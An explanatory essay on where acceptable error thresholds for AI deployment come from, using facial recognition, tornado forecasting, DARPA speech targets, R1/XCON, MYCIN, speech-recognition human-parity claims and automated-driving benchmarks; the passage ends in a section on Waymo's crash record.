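# Where acceptable error thresholds for AI deployment come from

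## What an error threshold says and what it leaves out

An error threshold is a limit on how often a system may go wrong. For artificial intelligence (AI), it is usually a number that a developer, buyer or regulator sets before the system goes into use. The system goes ahead if its error rate in testing is below that number, and otherwise goes back for more work. Such limits are called acceptance thresholds, and medicine, aviation and nuclear power had them long before AI did.

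In *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?*, Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2026) argue that the number depends on value judgements, though people often treat it as a technical fact about the system. Their example is software that looks for melanoma, a skin cancer, in images of moles. Value judgements are involved in choosing which errors to measure, how to combine the measurements, whose data to test on, and how much harm to tolerate. Someone who hears only the resulting percentage cannot recover any of these choices. Much of this comes down to simple arithmetic, though, and that is the place to start.

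### Errors per what?

An error rate is the number of errors divided by a denominator, such as the number of decisions, tasks, hours, miles or years.

A system that is right 99% of the time and makes 10 decisions a day makes one mistake every ten days on average, and its user can probably correct each one by hand. At 10 million decisions a day, the same system makes 100,000 mistakes daily. Engineers describe high success rates by counting the nines, so 99.9% is "three nines" and 99.999% is "five nines". Each extra nine cuts the error rate tenfold, but the number of mistakes stays the same if the system also makes ten times as many decisions.

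| Success rate | Nines | Errors at 10 decisions a day | Errors at 10 million decisions a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | two | one every 10 days | 100,000 a day |
| 99.9% | three | one every 100 days | 10,000 a day |
| 99.999% | five | one every 27 years | 100 a day |

Calculating an error rate requires a denominator, such as exposure, the amount of use during which a failure could have happened. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, complain that public records of AI failures rarely include exposure. They use these records to classify the causes of failure but not to calculate rates. For an AI agent, which carries out a task over many steps by using tools, they suggest measuring exposure in task-hours or tool calls. The choice matters because small error rates per step compound into a large one over a long task.

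Even when errors are counted honestly, the choice of denominator can greatly change the error rate. Live facial recognition compares the faces of passers-by with a watchlist of wanted people and alerts police officers to likely matches. London's Metropolitan Police put its false alert rate at 0.0003% of more than three million scanned faces, according to the BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'*. The South East Londoner, a local news site, took a rate of 0.56% for 2025 from the force's deployment records, down from 87.5% in 2020. Those two percentages must be shares of the alerts, since the system could not plausibly have flagged 87.5% of passers-by by mistake. The 0.56% is nearly two thousand times the 0.0003%, but both may well be correct. The rate per face is more useful to a commuter worried about a wrongful stop, while an officer deciding whether to trust an alert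 needs the rate per alert.

A trial by the British Transport Police, who cover the railways, is an extreme example of how much an error rate depends on whether it is counted per face or per alert. Big Brother Watch, a privacy campaign group, reports in its post *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026) that by June 2026 the cameras had scanned over 330,000 faces at London stations and produced one false alert and no correct ones. That is an error rate of 0.0003% per face, the same as the Metropolitan Police's, but 100% per alert. Liang (2026), in *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial*, later reports more than 500,000 faces scanned, still with one false match and no arrests directly from the technology. The error rate per face had fallen by about a third only because the cameras had scanned more people.

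Neither way of counting includes the wanted people whom the cameras failed to recognise. In the first 330,000 faces, either nobody on the watchlist came through the stations or the system missed them, and these figures don't show which.

### When the cases are rare

Suppose 1% of people have a disease, and a test for it returns "no" for everybody. Among 10,000 people, it is right about the 9,900 who are healthy and misses all 100 who are ill. Its accuracy, the share of all answers that are correct, is still 99%.

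Forecasters ran into this problem in 1884, as *The Finley Affair* (Murphy, 1996) recounts. J. P. Finley, a sergeant in the US Army Signal Corps, published the results of an experiment in predicting tornadoes, in which 96.6% of his 2,803 forecasts were right. Two months later, G. K. Gilbert pointed out that a forecaster who predicted "no tornado" every time would have been right 98.2% of the time, because tornadoes occurred on only 51 occasions. Finley predicted 28 of those, missed 23, and raised 72 false alarms.

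Finley's forecasts were still more useful than a constant "no", as scoring the tornado days and the quiet days separately shows. Sensitivity is the share of true cases that a test catches, and specificity is the share of non-cases that it correctly clears. Finley's sensitivity was 28 out of 51, or 55%, and his specificity was 2,680 out of 2,752, or 97%. The constant "no" has a sensitivity of zero and a specificity of 100%. Within months of Finley's paper, the logician C. S. Peirce proposed a score that amounts to sensitivity plus specificity minus one. Finley's forecasts score 0.523 and the constant "no" scores zero.

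The FDA, which regulates medical devices in the US, recommends in its *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007) that manufacturers report a test's sensitivity and specificity together. The guidance gives an example with 220 people. Of the 51 who have the condition, the new test detects 44 and misses 7, for a sensitivity of 86.3%. Of the 169 who do not have it, the test clears 168 and wrongly flags one, for a specificity of 99.4%.

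A threshold on sensitivity and specificity does not determine what share of a system's alarms will be wrong, because that also depends on how common the true cases are where the system is used. In the example above, nearly a quarter of the people have the condition, and 44 of the 45 people the test flags are ill. If the same test were used on 10,000 people of whom 1% are ill, with the same sensitivity and specificity, it would flag about 86 people who are ill and 59 who are not, so about two in five alarms would be false. In practice, the sensitivity and specificity may change too. The FDA warns that they can differ from study to study with the kinds of patients involved.

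### The other threshold

Many systems produce a score rather than a yes or no, and someone has to choose the score above which the system acts. This cut-off is the operating threshold. It is easy to confuse with the acceptance threshold, partly because people call both "the threshold".

Moving the operating threshold trades one kind of error for another. CMS, the US agency that runs the Medicare health programme, uses blood sugar as an example. If doctors lower the level at which they diagnose diabetes, they catch more people who have it but also wrongly diagnose more people who don't. Raising the level has the opposite effect. In facial recognition, the threshold applies to a score that measures how closely two faces resemble each other. The Metropolitan Police's *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026) lists the threshold for each deployment. On 6 January in Ilford, east London, it was 0.64, and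 the system compared an estimated 18,285 faces with a watchlist of 16,843 people and raised 12 alerts, all correct.

An acceptance threshold for the same cameras would be a different kind of number, such as a maximum rate of false alerts. A police force could meet almost any such maximum by setting the operating threshold so high that the cameras rarely raised an alert, but then they would rarely find anyone. An acceptance threshold that limits only one kind of error therefore constrains very little, so it has to limit both false alerts and misses at the same operating threshold.

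### How bad an error is

A plain error rate doesn't measure severity, which is how much harm an error does. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) criticizes the usual tests of AI agents on these grounds, because they report an average success rate in which a harmless formatting slip counts as much as a deleted file.

Rabanser and colleagues calculate their safety score with a formula from classical risk analysis, which multiplies the probability that an agent breaks a rule by the average severity when it does. They give a low-severity violation a weight of 0.25 and a high-severity one a weight of 1. This is better than just counting violations, but many small harms can still add up to the same score as one large one. An agent that does low-severity harm in 4% of its tasks gets the same score as an agent that does high-severity harm in 1%, and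 few people would consider them equally safe if the high-severity harm were the loss of a company's database. Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of their overall reliability average because an average can hide an agent that is safe 99% of the time and catastrophic the other 1%. They treat any decline in safety as a hard constraint.

People can disagree about where to draw the line between grades of severity. The Metropolitan Police's *Met wins judicial review over use of live facial recognition* reports 12 false alerts in a year and stresses that none led to an arrest. Arrest is a natural line for a police force to draw, but a count of wrongful arrests would leave out a case described in the South East Londoner, in which officers held a man named Thompson for 30 minutes, demanded scans of his fingerprints and threatened him with arrest, although he had shown them several identity documents.

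### What a complete threshold states

Pan and colleagues hold that a reliability claim means something only with a definition of failure, a description of the operating conditions, and evidence. For an acceptance threshold it helps to split these a little further. A complete one states:

- the error it counts
- the denominator
- the conditions of use
- the severity it covers
- the confidence it requires
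- who checks the output, and what they can see

What counts as an error is less obvious when a system does more than sort cases into two categories. Pan and colleagues count a correct answer as a failure if the system reached it by invalid reasoning, and they count it as a success when a system notices that its reasoning lacks support and passes the case to a human. A tester who looks only at final answers would mark the first case right and might well mark the second wrong, so the two methods could produce quite different error rates for the same system on the same tasks.

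Conditions of use matter because a system tested on easy cases can look more accurate than it will be in practice. The FDA describes studies that include very healthy people and severely ill people but leave out those in between, who are harder to diagnose. Adding more subjects of the same kinds does not correct the bias. Conditions also change after the test. Pan and colleagues point out that evidence about an AI system may no longer apply once its developer changes the model, the instructions, the tools or the documents it draws on, and developers of current systems make such changes very often.

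A test samples only some of the cases a system will meet, so the error rate it measures is uncertain. In the FDA's example, the test missed 7 of 51 true cases, a miss rate of 13.7%, but the 95% confidence interval runs up to 25.7%. This upper bound is the highest miss rate still compatible with the results at that confidence level. A buyer who required a miss rate below 20% would accept the test based on the measured rate but reject it based on the upper bound, so the threshold needs to specify which figure applies. Small samples also make it hard to compare error rates between groups. According to the BBC, eight of ten false alerts in the Metropolitan Police's report involved people from black ethnic backgrounds; the force called the sample very small and the imbalance not statistically significant. That may be right, but ten errors are also too few to rule out a real disparity.

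At the Metropolitan Police, trained officers review every alert before anyone acts on it. This can catch false alerts but not misses, because a missed face never reaches an officer's screen. The checker's role also affects how good the system has to be. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues argue that a melanoma detector that replaces check-ups by a dermatologist would have to outperform dermatologists, while a lower standard may do for one that only supplements visits to a general practitioner.

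A threshold for such a detector needs more detail than "95% accurate" if a hospital is to check it. A full version might read as follows (the figures are invented). Among adults who visit a general practitioner about a mole and have it photographed with the clinic's own camera, the software misses at most 5% of melanomas and at most 1% of those that have already begun to spread. It flags at most 20% of harmless moles. For all three rates, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval is within the limit. A dermatologist examines every flagged mole, and the general practitioner remains responsible for the rest.

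The law mostly leaves others to set these figures. *Article 9* of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to test them against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" before sale, and to reduce the remaining risk to a level judged acceptable, but it gives no figure for either. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues find that the Act also gives no figure for the "appropriate level of accuracy" it requires, and they doubt that the technical standards now in preparation will provide one.

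People set error thresholds in several ways. A developer may promise a threshold to a sponsor in return for funding. A tester may base it on a comparison, usually with the error rate of people who do the same work. An analyst may derive it from the losses each kind of error causes. A panel of experts may agree on it. A supplier and a customer may write it into a contract, with a penalty for missing it. A regulator may start with a risk budget, the total rate of harm that society will tolerate, and divide it among the parts of a system.

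## Targets promised to sponsors: early speech and expert systems

Researchers and their sponsors agreed on some of the earliest error limits in AI as part of funding deals. The researchers wanted money for a system that did not exist yet, and the sponsors wanted to know what they would get and when. Two well-documented cases are a speech programme that the US Defense Department funded from 1971 to 1976 and a computer program that the computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation began using in its factories in 1980.

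### A thousand words and 10% error

Around 1970, the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA, now DARPA), which funds research for the Defense Department, asked a study group led by Allen Newell of Carnegie Mellon University whether anyone could build a computer that understood ordinary connected speech. Science Applications Inc.'s *Minutes of the Speech Understanding Workshop* (1975) records an account of the bargaining by Bill Woods, a member of the group. ARPA first asked for a system that could handle a vocabulary of 10,000 words, any number of speakers and noisy input, and respond in real time, all within three years. After a couple of days the group replied, "No, we can't do that at all", but offered something smaller in five years.

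The smaller system would have a vocabulary of 1,000 words. Its users would speak into a microphone instead of a telephone, and could say only sentences that fitted an artificial grammar. According to Reddy's *Multi-System Approach to Speech Understanding*, it also had to make fewer than 10% semantic errors and use about 300 million computer instructions per second of speech. The group gave even this plan only "a reasonable chance of success", according to Kube-Dojo's *The DARPA SUR Program*, an unsigned online history that quotes the group's report.

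A semantic error is a misunderstanding that would make the system do the wrong thing. If someone says "show me the papers on chess" and the computer transcribes it as "show me papers on chess", it has made a word error but not a semantic one, because it will fetch the same papers. Hearsay-II, one of the systems that CMU built for the programme, got 42% of sentences wrong when using a fairly complex grammar, but its semantic error rate was only 26%. More than a third of the sentences it got wrong would therefore still have led to the right action.

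Woods explains how bargaining led to the smaller vocabulary and the later deadline, but not why the target error rate was 10%, and Reddy states the figure without giving a reason. Woods also describes experiments from early in the programme in which people tried to identify speech sounds from spectrograms, which are pictures of the frequencies in a recording. They had an error rate of about 25% even when they could name several candidates. When a computer listed the words that fitted their partial readings and they could use grammar and meaning to choose among them, they identified 96% of the words, and nearly all the remaining mistakes were confusions of "a" with "the". These results made a 10% target look attainable, but they didn't show how many errors a user would tolerate.

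The people who proposed the target also had an interest in it. Newell (1974), in *A Review of Research in Information Processing*, credits the group's report with starting the programme, and notes that CMU had been working on speech since 1969. Newell and Raj Reddy, another member of the group, were at CMU, and Woods worked for the research firm Bolt, Beranek and Newman. *Voice Technology for Interactive Real-Time Command/Control Systems Application* (Breaux, Curran and Huff, 1977) lists both organisations among the main contractors. Such conflicts of interest are hard to avoid, because the people who know what is achievable usually hope to be paid to achieve it. But it means the 10% was partly the builders' own estimate of what they could deliver.

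### Harpy meets the target

CMU demonstrated its Harpy system in September 1976. It answered spoken requests for documents using a vocabulary of 1,011 words, with a semantic error rate of 5% and a word error rate of 3%, and it needed about a tenth of the computing the target allowed. Reddy, whose group built it, calls the effort one of the few five-year predictions in AI to come true on time and within budget.

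Harpy's success depended heavily on the conditions the study group had negotiated. According to Kube-Dojo, the demonstration used five speakers, each of whom first read 20 to 30 sentences so that the system could be tuned to their voice. Reddy also reports tests on strings of spoken digits, a far easier task. Harpy got 2% of the digits wrong when tuned to the speaker. Without tuning, it got 7% wrong over 20 speakers, ten of them new to the system, and as much as 11% wrong over a telephone. ARPA had originally asked for a system that could handle both telephones and unfamiliar voices. If ARPA had insisted on them and kept the 10% limit, Harpy would probably have failed.

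With the same simple grammar as Harpy, Hearsay-II missed the target, with a semantic error rate of about 16% on roughly 100 sentences from its own training data. Reddy's introduction describes the two systems as having similar accuracy, which is generous because Hearsay-II made three times as many semantic errors as Harpy. Kube-Dojo reports that the other contractors' systems also missed the target. It also reports that Hearsay-II's design became a major idea in AI, a contribution that a single limit on errors didn't measure.

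The 10% target did not commit ARPA to do anything once the researchers had achieved it, and ARPA ended the programme. In November 1975, ten months before the demonstration and before anyone knew whether a system would meet the target, ARPA's Major Carlstrom told the workshop that the programme would end in another year and that funding at the same level would probably be hard to get. In *An Interview with Allen Newell* (Norberg, 1991), Newell recalls how George Heilmeier, then ARPA's director, tried to cut back AI research, and speech recognition in particular. In an address that Breaux and colleagues printed in 1977, Commander Mike Curran of the US Navy noted that total government and industry funding for voice technology was growing despite the end of ARPA's programme, and was shifting from basic research towards engineering.

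### A guess becomes a commitment

Digital Equipment Corporation let its customers choose the parts of their computers from a long list, so most of the machines it sold were one of a kind. For each order, a technical editor had to spot missing or incompatible parts and draw diagrams showing how everything fitted together. Digital had tried and failed several times to write a program for this. In December 1978, John McDermott of CMU proposed an expert system, a program that applies rules drawn from human specialists. Digital would not pay for it without seeing a prototype, so McDermott built R1, which Digital later called XCON. By April 1979, R1 had about 250 rules and could configure simple orders for one model, the VAX-11/780.

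Digital then wanted to know how long a full version would take. McDermott recounts in *The Formative Years* that this was hard to estimate because he did not yet understand how complex the task was. Judging by R1's mistakes on harder orders, he guessed that it already contained about half the knowledge the job required, and suggested that four or five months would be enough for a usable version. After some discussion, that suggestion "somehow became a commitment" that CMU would deliver, by the end of September, a program that configured at least 75% of orders correctly and that people could easily modify to handle the rest.

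The guess was wrong. R1 had about 750 rules by the end of September, three times as many as in April. If the number of rules is a fair measure of knowledge, R1 had started with a third of what it needed. The team still finished a day and a half before the deadline. McDermott doesn't explain why he chose 75%, or describe a test in September that showed R1 had reached it.

The 75% target was hard to meet. A typical order had about 90 components and took R1 about 1,000 steps to configure. If mistakes were equally likely at every step and any one of them spoiled the order, R1 could make only about three mistakes per 10,000 steps and still get 75% of orders right. The second half of the commitment mattered at least as much as the percentage, because both sides expected R1 to keep making mistakes and wanted to be sure someone could correct them.

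### Fifty orders and six experts

In October and November 1979, Digital ran a formal test to decide whether R1 could replace human experts at the task. It gave R1 the 50 most recent orders, and six experts checked the results in batches of ten. They spent eight hours on the first order, two on the second and about an hour on each of the others. After each batch, McDermott corrected the faulty rules, a Digital engineer corrected the faulty component data, and R1 processed the failed orders again with the next batch.

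R1 made 12 mistakes, but McDermott does not say how many of the 50 orders they affected. If each was in a different order, R1 got 38 orders right, or 76%, which is barely above the commitment. If several were in the same order, it did better. All but two of the mistakes concerned details finer than those Digital's human configurers worked out. Counting only the other two, R1 got at least 48 orders right, or 96%. The same test therefore supports a minimum of 76% or 96%, depending on what counts as an error.

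Neither percentage describes a single version of R1, because the program changed after every batch. Fixing faults as they appear is a sensible way to improve a program, but it makes the test results hard to interpret. The finished version was probably better than the average of the versions tested, but nobody tried it on 50 new orders to measure the difference.

This test decided whether Digital would use R1, but McDermott mentions no pass mark for it. The experts were very impressed, and thought R1 would probably do better than people because people's attention lapses. They concluded that at least one plant should start using it regularly. The 75% had been a condition of delivery, but Digital relied on expert judgement when deciding to deploy R1.

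Digital also had a person check R1's work. The technical editor for the VAX-11/780 became R1's "supervisor" and examined its diagrams before passing the correct ones to the technicians who assembled the machines. Most of R1's mistakes would therefore have taken up the supervisor's time rather than led to a badly built computer.

### What happened in the plants

After the test, people at Digital expected R1 to soon configure at least 90% of orders correctly. From May to December 1980, the staff who supervised it filed problem reports on about 40% of orders, and its poor performance disturbed many people.

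The reports exaggerate the problem. Digital traced them to five causes, in roughly equal shares: wrong component data, wrong rules, missing rules, errors in the information people typed in, and confusion by the person reporting, when nothing was wrong. Each cause therefore accounts for about 8% of orders, and R1's error rate depends on which causes count as its errors.

| What counts as an error | Approximate share of orders |
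|---|---|
| Every problem report | 40% |
| Reports of real problems only | 32% |
| Real problems, except input errors | 24% |
| Wrong or missing rules only | 16% |

These figures are accurate only if supervisors reported every fault, and they may have missed some. The bottom row is the fairest measure of CMU's work, because CMU was responsible for the rules and Digital for the component data. A plant manager would have cared more about the second row, because a wrong diagram is useless whoever caused the mistake. The third row covers everything inside R1, and by that measure about 76% of orders were right, which is almost exactly what McDermott had promised but well short of the 90% that people had come to expect.

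McDermott attributes the errors to the fact that R1 had so far processed only a tiny fraction of the possible orders. In the first half of 1980, he and three colleagues had also rewritten R1 in a new version of its programming language, cutting it from about 750 rules to about 500, so the plants were no longer using the program that the six experts had checked. The average order had become considerably more complex by June. More plants started using R1, and in October Digital extended it to a second model of computer. McDermott doesn't say how much these changes contributed to the errors, but conditions were now so different that the 1979 test results could not reliably predict R1's performance.

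Measuring R1 against the 75% target could not have revealed another problem. About a fifth of orders arrived incomplete, and one of the main reasons for building R1 was to add the missing parts. In July 1980, a plant manager complained that this made R1 less helpful. The plant assembled what it could from the parts listed and asked the customer about the rest, so it couldn't use a diagram that included extra parts. The fix took less than a month of one person's work. R1 now configured incomplete orders twice, once with the missing parts and once without.

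By 1981, McDermott worried more broadly that some of R1's supporters still thought of it as an ordinary program that people could eventually finish and rid of bugs. He thought it was more like a human expert, and as he put it, "When experts are finished, on the other hand, they're dead." R1 would always make some mistakes, and he doubted whether Digital, or any large company, would be emotionally ready to give much responsibility to a program it knew to be fallible.

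Polit's *R1 and Beyond*, an insider's account published in the winter of 1985, describes a dependable system of 2,500 rules that had become an integral part of Digital's manufacturing and configured every VAX-11 made in the United States. Digital's engineers needed about a year, and a lot of help from CMU, before they could maintain the system themselves, and they kept revising it as new parts came out. Polit gives no error rate. By then, Digital seems to have been judging the system by whether the plants could rely on it and whether its own staff could keep it up to date.

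### What a promised number is good for

A promised error rate is useful to a sponsor because it fixes what the money will buy and by when. Without the 10% limit, each speech contractor could have chosen its own measure of success in 1976, and ARPA would have had trouble telling Harpy from the systems that fell short. The commitment at Digital served a similar purpose on a smaller scale. The company funded nothing until it had seen a prototype, then supported work on a version of R1 that was to get 75% of orders right, and began using the system only after the formal test. Research funders call such a checkpoint a go/no-go decision because the project stops if the results are too poor.

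A sponsor making a go/no-go decision mainly needs to know whether the work is progressing fast enough to deserve more money. Whether a system is fit for use depends instead on the effects of its errors. One wrong order in four might have been intolerable if R1's diagrams had gone unchecked to the assembly line, but Digital might have been happy with one in two if checking had taken only a few seconds. The commitment would have been 75% in either case, because it came from a guess about how fast McDermott could add rules.

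The speech target was somewhat better in this respect, since a semantic error is by definition one that leads to the wrong action. But the ten per cent limit was the same for every wrong action. A misunderstood request is a small nuisance to someone searching a library, who can repeat it. The same error rate would be far too high for spoken commands to an aircraft, a use that the military sponsors of later voice research had in mind.

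Bargaining also gives builders a reason to promise less than they expect to achieve. McDermott attributes R1's survival at Digital partly to its rarely doing worse than people expected, and partly to its spokesmen, who worked hard to keep those expectations low. Keeping expectations low probably saved a useful program, but it also means that a promised figure may reflect the builder's caution more than how good the system needs to be.

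A sponsor can instead base the target on how the output will be used. A tutorial at IJCAI (2015), an international AI conference, describes the aim of EARS, a later DARPA speech programme, as transcripts accurate enough for people to read and understand easily, and for machines to summarise and translate. Researchers could turn such an aim into a number by giving readers transcripts with different error rates and seeing where they start to lose the meaning. The tutorial adds that error rates vary a lot between speakers and tend to be lower for men and native speakers. It therefore recommends reporting the share of people for whom the rate stays below a given limit, which would require far more than Harpy's five speakers.

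## Matching a human: doctors, transcribers and drivers

A tester can measure how often people make mistakes at a job and require the machine to do no worse, instead of bargaining over a number. These people are called the human comparator. The tester has to choose the people, choose the cases for them and the machine, and score both in the same way. Someone then has to decide whether the machine must only match the human error rate (parity) or beat it by some margin.

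Using human performance as the threshold is attractive because society already tolerates the errors that doctors and drivers make, so nobody has to decide from scratch how many are acceptable. But the human error rate depends on choices about how to measure it. In one early comparison of human and machine speech recognition, the human error rate fell tenfold when the testers changed how they scored the listeners.

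### MYCIN and the meningitis specialists

MYCIN, an expert system built at Stanford University in the 1970s, recommended drugs for serious infections. An early test of its advice on blood infections was hard to interpret because the specialists disagreed about the best treatment for each patient. The test was also not blind, so the judges' opinions of computers could have influenced their scores.

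*An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979) describes a blind test on meningitis. A physician unfamiliar with MYCIN's methods picked ten difficult cases from a county hospital's records. MYCIN, five Stanford faculty specialists, a research fellow in infectious diseases, a resident and a medical student each chose a treatment for every case based on the same written summaries. The people could use textbooks and take as long as they liked. The testers added the treatment the hospital had actually given, making ten prescriptions per case.

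Eight specialists from other institutions then judged the prescriptions without knowing who had written them, or that one of the prescribers was a computer. They counted a prescription as acceptable if it matched their own choice or was a reasonable alternative.

| Prescriber | Share of 80 ratings that were "acceptable" | Cases (of 10) in which most judges accepted the treatment | Cases in which the treatment missed a treatable cause |
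|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 65% | 7 | 0 |
| Highest-rated faculty specialist | 62.5% | 5 | 1 |
| Average of five faculty specialists | 55.5% | 4.4 | 0.4 |
| Lowest-rated faculty specialist | 42.5% | 3 | 0 |
| Treatment the hospital gave | 57.5% | 7 | 0 |
| Resident | 45% | 3 | 1 |
| Medical student | 30% | 1 | 3 |

"As good as a Stanford specialist" could therefore mean anything from 42.5% to 62.5%. MYCIN passes at any threshold in that range, but whether it beats every other prescriber depends on the scoring. It has the highest share of acceptable ratings, but it ties with the hospital's doctors when the majority decides, and it is one of five prescribers that always covered the germ responsible. The hospital's doctors also always covered it, partly because they prescribed more drugs than necessary. They gave two or three drugs in eight of the cases, and in six of those, one drug or none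 would have been enough.

A pass mark of 80% for treating this life-threatening disease would have ruled out MYCIN, which scored 65%, and every specialist too, because the judges disagreed with each other. In one case, MYCIN and four of the judges chose penicillin alone. The other four wanted to add a second drug and marked MYCIN's choice as unacceptable. When experts disagree on the right answer, using human performance as the standard at least sets a score that somebody can reach.

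The test was too small to show that MYCIN was better than the specialists. MYCIN beat the best of them by two ratings out of 80, and all 80 concerned the same ten patients. Yu and colleagues found a statistically significant difference among the ten prescribers, but that group included the student. They conclude only that MYCIN "compares favorably" with the specialists, which seems right.

Hospitals never used MYCIN. *Major Lessons from This Work*, the closing chapter of the developers' book about the project, says they planned to test it on hospital wards but never did, and that they retired its knowledge of infectious diseases in 1978, the year before the meningitis results appeared in a medical journal. The chapter attributes this to unexpected lessons about putting such a program into clinical use. Yu and colleagues had left practical questions open, including whether doctors would accept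 the program, whether patients would do better, and what it would cost. Their test also gave MYCIN a finished summary of each case, so it didn't measure the work of entering a patient's details on a busy ward. MYCIN matched the experts at choosing drugs, but that alone did not give hospitals a reason to install it, whereas R1 had a customer that already wanted the job automated.

### Two measurements of human transcribers

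Speech researchers began by promising their sponsors a maximum error rate, and later compared their systems with people. Lippmann (1997), in *Speech recognition by machines and humans*, collected the comparisons then available. One used recordings of people reading strings of digits. Listeners who could replay the recordings and earned a bonus for accuracy got 0.105% of the strings wrong when the sound was degraded. Taking the majority vote of three listeners cut this to 0.01%. With clear sound, the estimate for individual listeners was 0.009%. The best machine had an error rate of 0.72%, about 7 times the highest of these human figures and 80 times the lowest.

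Lippmann warns that such comparisons can make both humans and machines look more accurate than they are. Taking a majority vote among listeners or correcting their spelling sometimes halves the human error rate. The machine figures come from the best system for each set of recordings, and no single system was best on all of them.

Researchers widely cited a human error rate of 4% for transcribing telephone conversations. When Xiong, Droppo and colleagues at Microsoft looked for the origin of this figure in *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition* (2016), they found only a "personal communication". So they measured the rate themselves on two standard sets of recordings. In Switchboard, strangers discuss an assigned topic, and in CallHome, friends and relatives chat. Microsoft already sent recordings to a transcription company every week, and one week the researchers included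 the test recordings without comment. They announced that their system had reached human parity.

IBM then commissioned its own measurement on the same recordings and found much lower human error rates (Saon, Kurata and colleagues, 2017, *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines*).

| Share of words wrong | Switchboard (strangers) | CallHome (friends and family) |
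|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's transcribers | 5.9% | 11.3% |
| Microsoft's system, 2016 | 5.8% | 11.0% |
| IBM's three transcribers | 5.1% to 5.6% | 6.8% to 7.8% |
| IBM's system, 2017 | 5.5% | 10.3% |

IBM chose transcribers for the quality of their past work. They listened to each recording three or four times and spent 12 to 14 hours on every hour of speech, and a senior colleague then checked the results. *The Microsoft 2017 Conversational Speech Recognition System* (2017) says that IBM's transcribers could also use the rest of the conversation as context. Microsoft's transcribers also had a second person correct their work, but they did the job as part of an ordinary week's work and heard the same short, isolated segments as the machine.

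Both measurements are reasonable, but they suit different purposes. Microsoft's figure is the better guide for a company deciding whether to replace its transcription service, because the company needs to know how many errors that service makes on a normal day. IBM's figure is more useful to a researcher who wants to know how much room for improvement is left.

Even within IBM's test, the result depends on which transcriber the system is compared with. IBM's system made fewer errors on Switchboard than one of the three transcribers and more than the other two. Saon and colleagues compared it with the best transcriber and concluded that it had not yet reached parity. Microsoft's claim of parity was based on a gap of 0.1 percentage points, or about 21 words in a test of 21,400.

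The choice of recordings affected the comparison more than the choice of transcribers. Saon and colleagues point out that 36 of the 40 speakers in the Switchboard test also appear in the training data, and that the systems were very good at memorising speech patterns. On CallHome, where the training data was a poor match, IBM's system made about 50% more errors than IBM's best transcriber. Saon and colleagues thought human parity was within reach on Switchboard but called it "a distant dream" on CallHome.

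By August 2017, Microsoft had reduced its error rate on Switchboard to 5.1%, the same as IBM's best transcriber. Another Microsoft paper, *Comparing Human and Machine Errors in Conversational Speech Transcription* (2017), calls the human error rate a "moving target". These systems are long out of date, so their error rates don't show what current speech recognition can do.

### Which driver?

Several governments have made human drivers a legal benchmark for automated driving. In Britain, the Automated Vehicles Act's section *Statement of safety principles* (2024) requires the government to aim for vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". UN rules for driverless vehicles contain a similar requirement, according to UN News (2026).

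The EU uses a lower standard. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), in its original text, defines a risk as unreasonable if it is higher than that of a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations. That comparison includes bad drivers as well as good ones. In a footnote, the Commission suggests an indicative limit of one death per 10 million hours of operation, based on accident data for buses, coaches, trucks and cars. At an average of 30 miles an hour, that is one death per 300 million miles. A manufacturer may use another measure if it can show that the risk is not unreasonable.

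A British government consultation, *Automated vehicles* (2026), explains why "careful and competent" is a higher standard than "average". The average includes drivers who are drunk, distracted or impaired, and skilled drivers who don't always take care. Britain's law reform bodies had earlier offered three possible standards: a competent and careful driver, a driver who is never at fault in an accident, and anything safer overall than the average driver. Everyone who responded wanted automated vehicles to be safer than human drivers in general, but they disagreed about which standard to use.

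Nobody knows how often a careful and competent driver crashes. Police record crashes, and governments estimate the total miles people drive, but Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in the US, points out that no one has good figures for the miles people drive while sober and paying attention. The same person may be attentive for most of a journey and look at a phone for the rest. Without those figures, regulators can't calculate a crash rate for driverless cars to match, so they have to define the standard in some other way.

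One way to define the standard for self-driving cars is to describe how a good driver behaves. The British draft covers vehicle control, spotting and reacting to hazards, obeying traffic rules, dealing with other road users, and adapting to road conditions. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering a more specific comparison, with a driver good enough to enter the training programme for driving examiners. Guidance for the UN rules leaves the choice to manufacturers. According to the summary in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, they should explain how they apply the concept, and no approach is presumed better. Two manufacturers could therefore meet the same legal standard by comparing their cars with different drivers.

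Another way is to simulate the driver. UN Regulation 157, which covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways, includes two mathematical models of a competent and careful driver. Regulators can use them to decide whether such a driver could have prevented a crash. In one model, when another car moves more than 0.375 metres from the centre of the next lane, the driver takes 0.4 seconds to notice the risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking. The driver brakes only if a collision is less than two seconds away. The regulation gives no source for these values, although a Japanese industry document provides some background.

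Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2025), in *Validation of human benchmark models for automated driving system approval*, ran both models through reconstructions of 38 real near-crashes on American roads, in which another car cut in abruptly and the driver braked in time. The model with the fixed reaction time crashed in three cases, never braked in four, and braked later than the real driver in another 24. The other model, which responds in proportion to the threat, avoided every crash and braked earlier than the real driver in 28 cases. They conclude that the fixed-reaction model does not represent a competent driver, as it is supposed to, and that the proportional model is too careful.

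This test is somewhat biased against the models, because a collection of near-crashes includes only drivers who avoided a crash. The three crashes are still a problem for the regulation. If the model crashes in a situation, a regulator may judge the crash unpreventable and excuse an automated car that also crashes there, even though an ordinary driver did not.

Waymo uses its own simulated human driver, who is unimpaired and watching the hazard, as a benchmark. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) explains that engineers can make the test stricter by changing the model's response time, much like choosing a driver from a different percentile of the population. Many response times could count as those of an attentive human, so a company's claim that its car matches one means little unless it states the response time it used.

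### Waymo's crash record

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. The company compares their crashes with those of all human drivers on similar roads in the same areas. It leaves out motorways and gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. This matching is essential because human crash rates differ so much between cities.

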